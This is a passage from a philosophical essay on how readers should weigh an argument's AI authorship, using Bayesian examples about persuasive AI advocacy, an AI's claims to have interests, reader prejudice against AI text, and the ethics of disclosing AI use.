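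Ignoring authorship would be irrational here, because the reader needs to know how easily the author could have argued this well for a false conclusion. On the earlier figures, a very skilled advocate can argue this well for 98% of true conclusions and 90% of false ones, so the argument should raise the reader's credence only from 0.02 to 0.022. The weaker advocate can do so for 60% of true conclusions and 10% of false ones, so the same argument should raise it to 0.11. Learning that a highly persuasive system wrote the argument should therefore bring the credence most of the way back to 0.02, but not below it, since the system's skill is no evidence that insects don't matter.

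AI authorship also lets the reader estimate those figures with a test that few human authors would agree to. The reader can ask the same system to argue at equal length that people have no duties to insects, or to argue for several conclusions the reader knows to be false. If these arguments are just as convincing, the original is almost no evidence for its conclusion.

This caution could make people miss moral progress. The case against slavery startled many of those who first heard it, and accepting it would have meant sacrifice for them. An AI system might one day notice something equally important. But the reader distrusts the argument because it has thirty steps, not because it calls for moral reform. Abolitionists could make their case briefly, from premises about cruelty and freedom that many of their opponents already applied to themselves. The reader can ask the system for the shortest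 version of its argument. If that version depends only on a few premises that the reader accepts on reflection, the author no longer matters much. If the argument can't be shortened, the reader can still have other people check the steps the conclusion depends on most, and give a little money before giving most of it.

### An argument for AI rights by an AI

Suppose an AI system argues that any being with interests deserves legal protection, that AI systems like itself have interests, and that they therefore deserve legal protection. The reader can test the first premise with examples, such as animals and infants, and should ignore the authorship when doing so. The second premise is partly the author's report about itself, so the authorship is relevant to judging it.

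Human writing is full of people describing what they want and feel, so a system that has learned from it may say that it has interests whether or not it does. If the system would say so 90% of the time with interests and 85% of the time without them, its report should raise a reader's credence that it has them from 0.10 to only about 0.105. If its developer trained it to deny having interests, its denial is just as uninformative. A reader who assumed that an independent expert on AI wrote the essay should therefore lower their credence in the second premise on learning that the system wrote it. Ignoring the authorship would be irrational, but so would treating the report as evidence that AI systems have no interests.

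Some people rely on more than such reports. In a comment on *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, one person who had often asked language models about their own "enslavement" says that to count as a person, a model must have fairly stable preferences that it can express, pass a text version of the mirror test for self-recognition, talk fluently about Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", and pass the Sally–Anne test of understanding that another person can have a false belief. Stable preferences may be relevant to whether a system has interests. But training on philosophy would make a system fluent about Descartes whether or not it had interests, so that fluency has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

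The author would benefit from the essay's conclusion, and a reader might also dismiss the essay for that reason. But people benefit from denying the conclusion, since they can then use AI systems without asking what the systems want. A developer could gain if people believed its product was a person, or lose if the law limited how it could use the product. These interests are a reason to check everyone's arguments, not only the AI system's.

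The most troubling objection is that if AI systems do have interests, discounting their reports means ignoring the only sources that could have first-hand knowledge of those interests. Peter made a similar mistake when he dismissed what the women in his house told him about sexist applicants. Their objections were evidence because they objected to most sexist applicants and few others, but nobody has shown that an AI system's reports depend on its interests in a similar way. A system that described its own feelings without ever having encountered human talk about feelings would provide much stronger evidence. Until someone finds such evidence, the reader should keep a credence near 0.10 that AI systems have interests, which might still be high enough to justify some easy precautions.

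### A reader who is prejudiced against AI

Some readers stop engaging with a text once they suspect that AI helped write it. *midtermist12's quick takes* complains that the most popular comments on a post written with AI help were about detecting the AI and not about the post's ideas. The post's author had read and evaluated the text at every stage and, because of a full-time job, would not have written a post without that help.

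People don't always count AI help against a message's sender. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which 399 participants judged the senders of messages. When a label said that AI had helped write the message, participants took an apology as weaker evidence that its sender was warm, and a message blaming someone else as weaker evidence that its sender was cold. This discounting is reasonable when the question is what the sender is like, but it would be a mistake to extend it to reasoning that readers can check for themselves.

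Suppose a prejudiced reader gives an essay a credence of 0.60 based on its text. Given the text, AI authorship has a true likelihood ratio of 0.9, which would lower the credence to 0.57. The reader uses 0.2 instead and ends up at 0.23. For this reader, ignoring the authorship is both fair and more accurate, since 0.60 is much closer to 0.57 than 0.23 is. Readers who suspect they have this prejudice, or who are too impressed by AI, can have someone remove the label or can write down a credence before looking at it.

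Authors could abuse this reasoning by hiding their use of AI on the grounds that readers are prejudiced. That would take the information away from readers who use it well, and nobody could tell whether ten essays came from ten people or one AI system. A reader may choose not to look at a label, but this doesn't entitle the author to leave it off. One compromise is for authors to explain at the end of a text how they used AI, so that readers can judge the content first if they want to.

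### To whom fairness is owed

In Miranda Fricker's sense, testimonial injustice wrongs a speaker as someone who knows things. If an AI system knows nothing and has no interests, a reader who dismisses its argument out of prejudice makes a mistake but doesn't wrong the system. Bell treats relying too little on AI as the counterpart of giving a person too little credibility, but the comparison is about the reader's error and doesn't imply that the AI is wronged.

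Other parties may still have a complaint. A person who used AI to express ideas they had thought through, as midtermist12 did, can object if readers ignore those ideas. If the shrimp essay is sound and readers reject it only because an AI wrote it, farmed shrimp are harmed. Shrimp farmers may be harmed if the essay is unsound and readers accept it because AI seems objective. Anyone who judges on behalf of others, such as an editor or ethics committee member, also owes those people an accurate judgment, which may require considering the source.

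Authors also owe readers honesty about using AI. TsviBT objects largely on readers' behalf, because a person who presents AI text as their own leads readers to rely on knowledge and effort that may not exist. Disclosing AI use can put an author at a disadvantage with prejudiced readers, but keeping quiet would instead disadvantage everyone who has to decide how far to trust the text.

Being fair to these people means applying one standard to all authors, which doesn't always require ignoring authorship. A reader who accepts an unreferenced claim about shrimp from a stranger, but demands references from an AI system with a better record, is unfair to the person who published the system's work, while a reader who does the reverse is unfair to the stranger. If it turns out that AI systems can be wronged, the same standard would protect them too, since even a human author can't reasonably ask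 for more than an accurate estimate of their own reliability.
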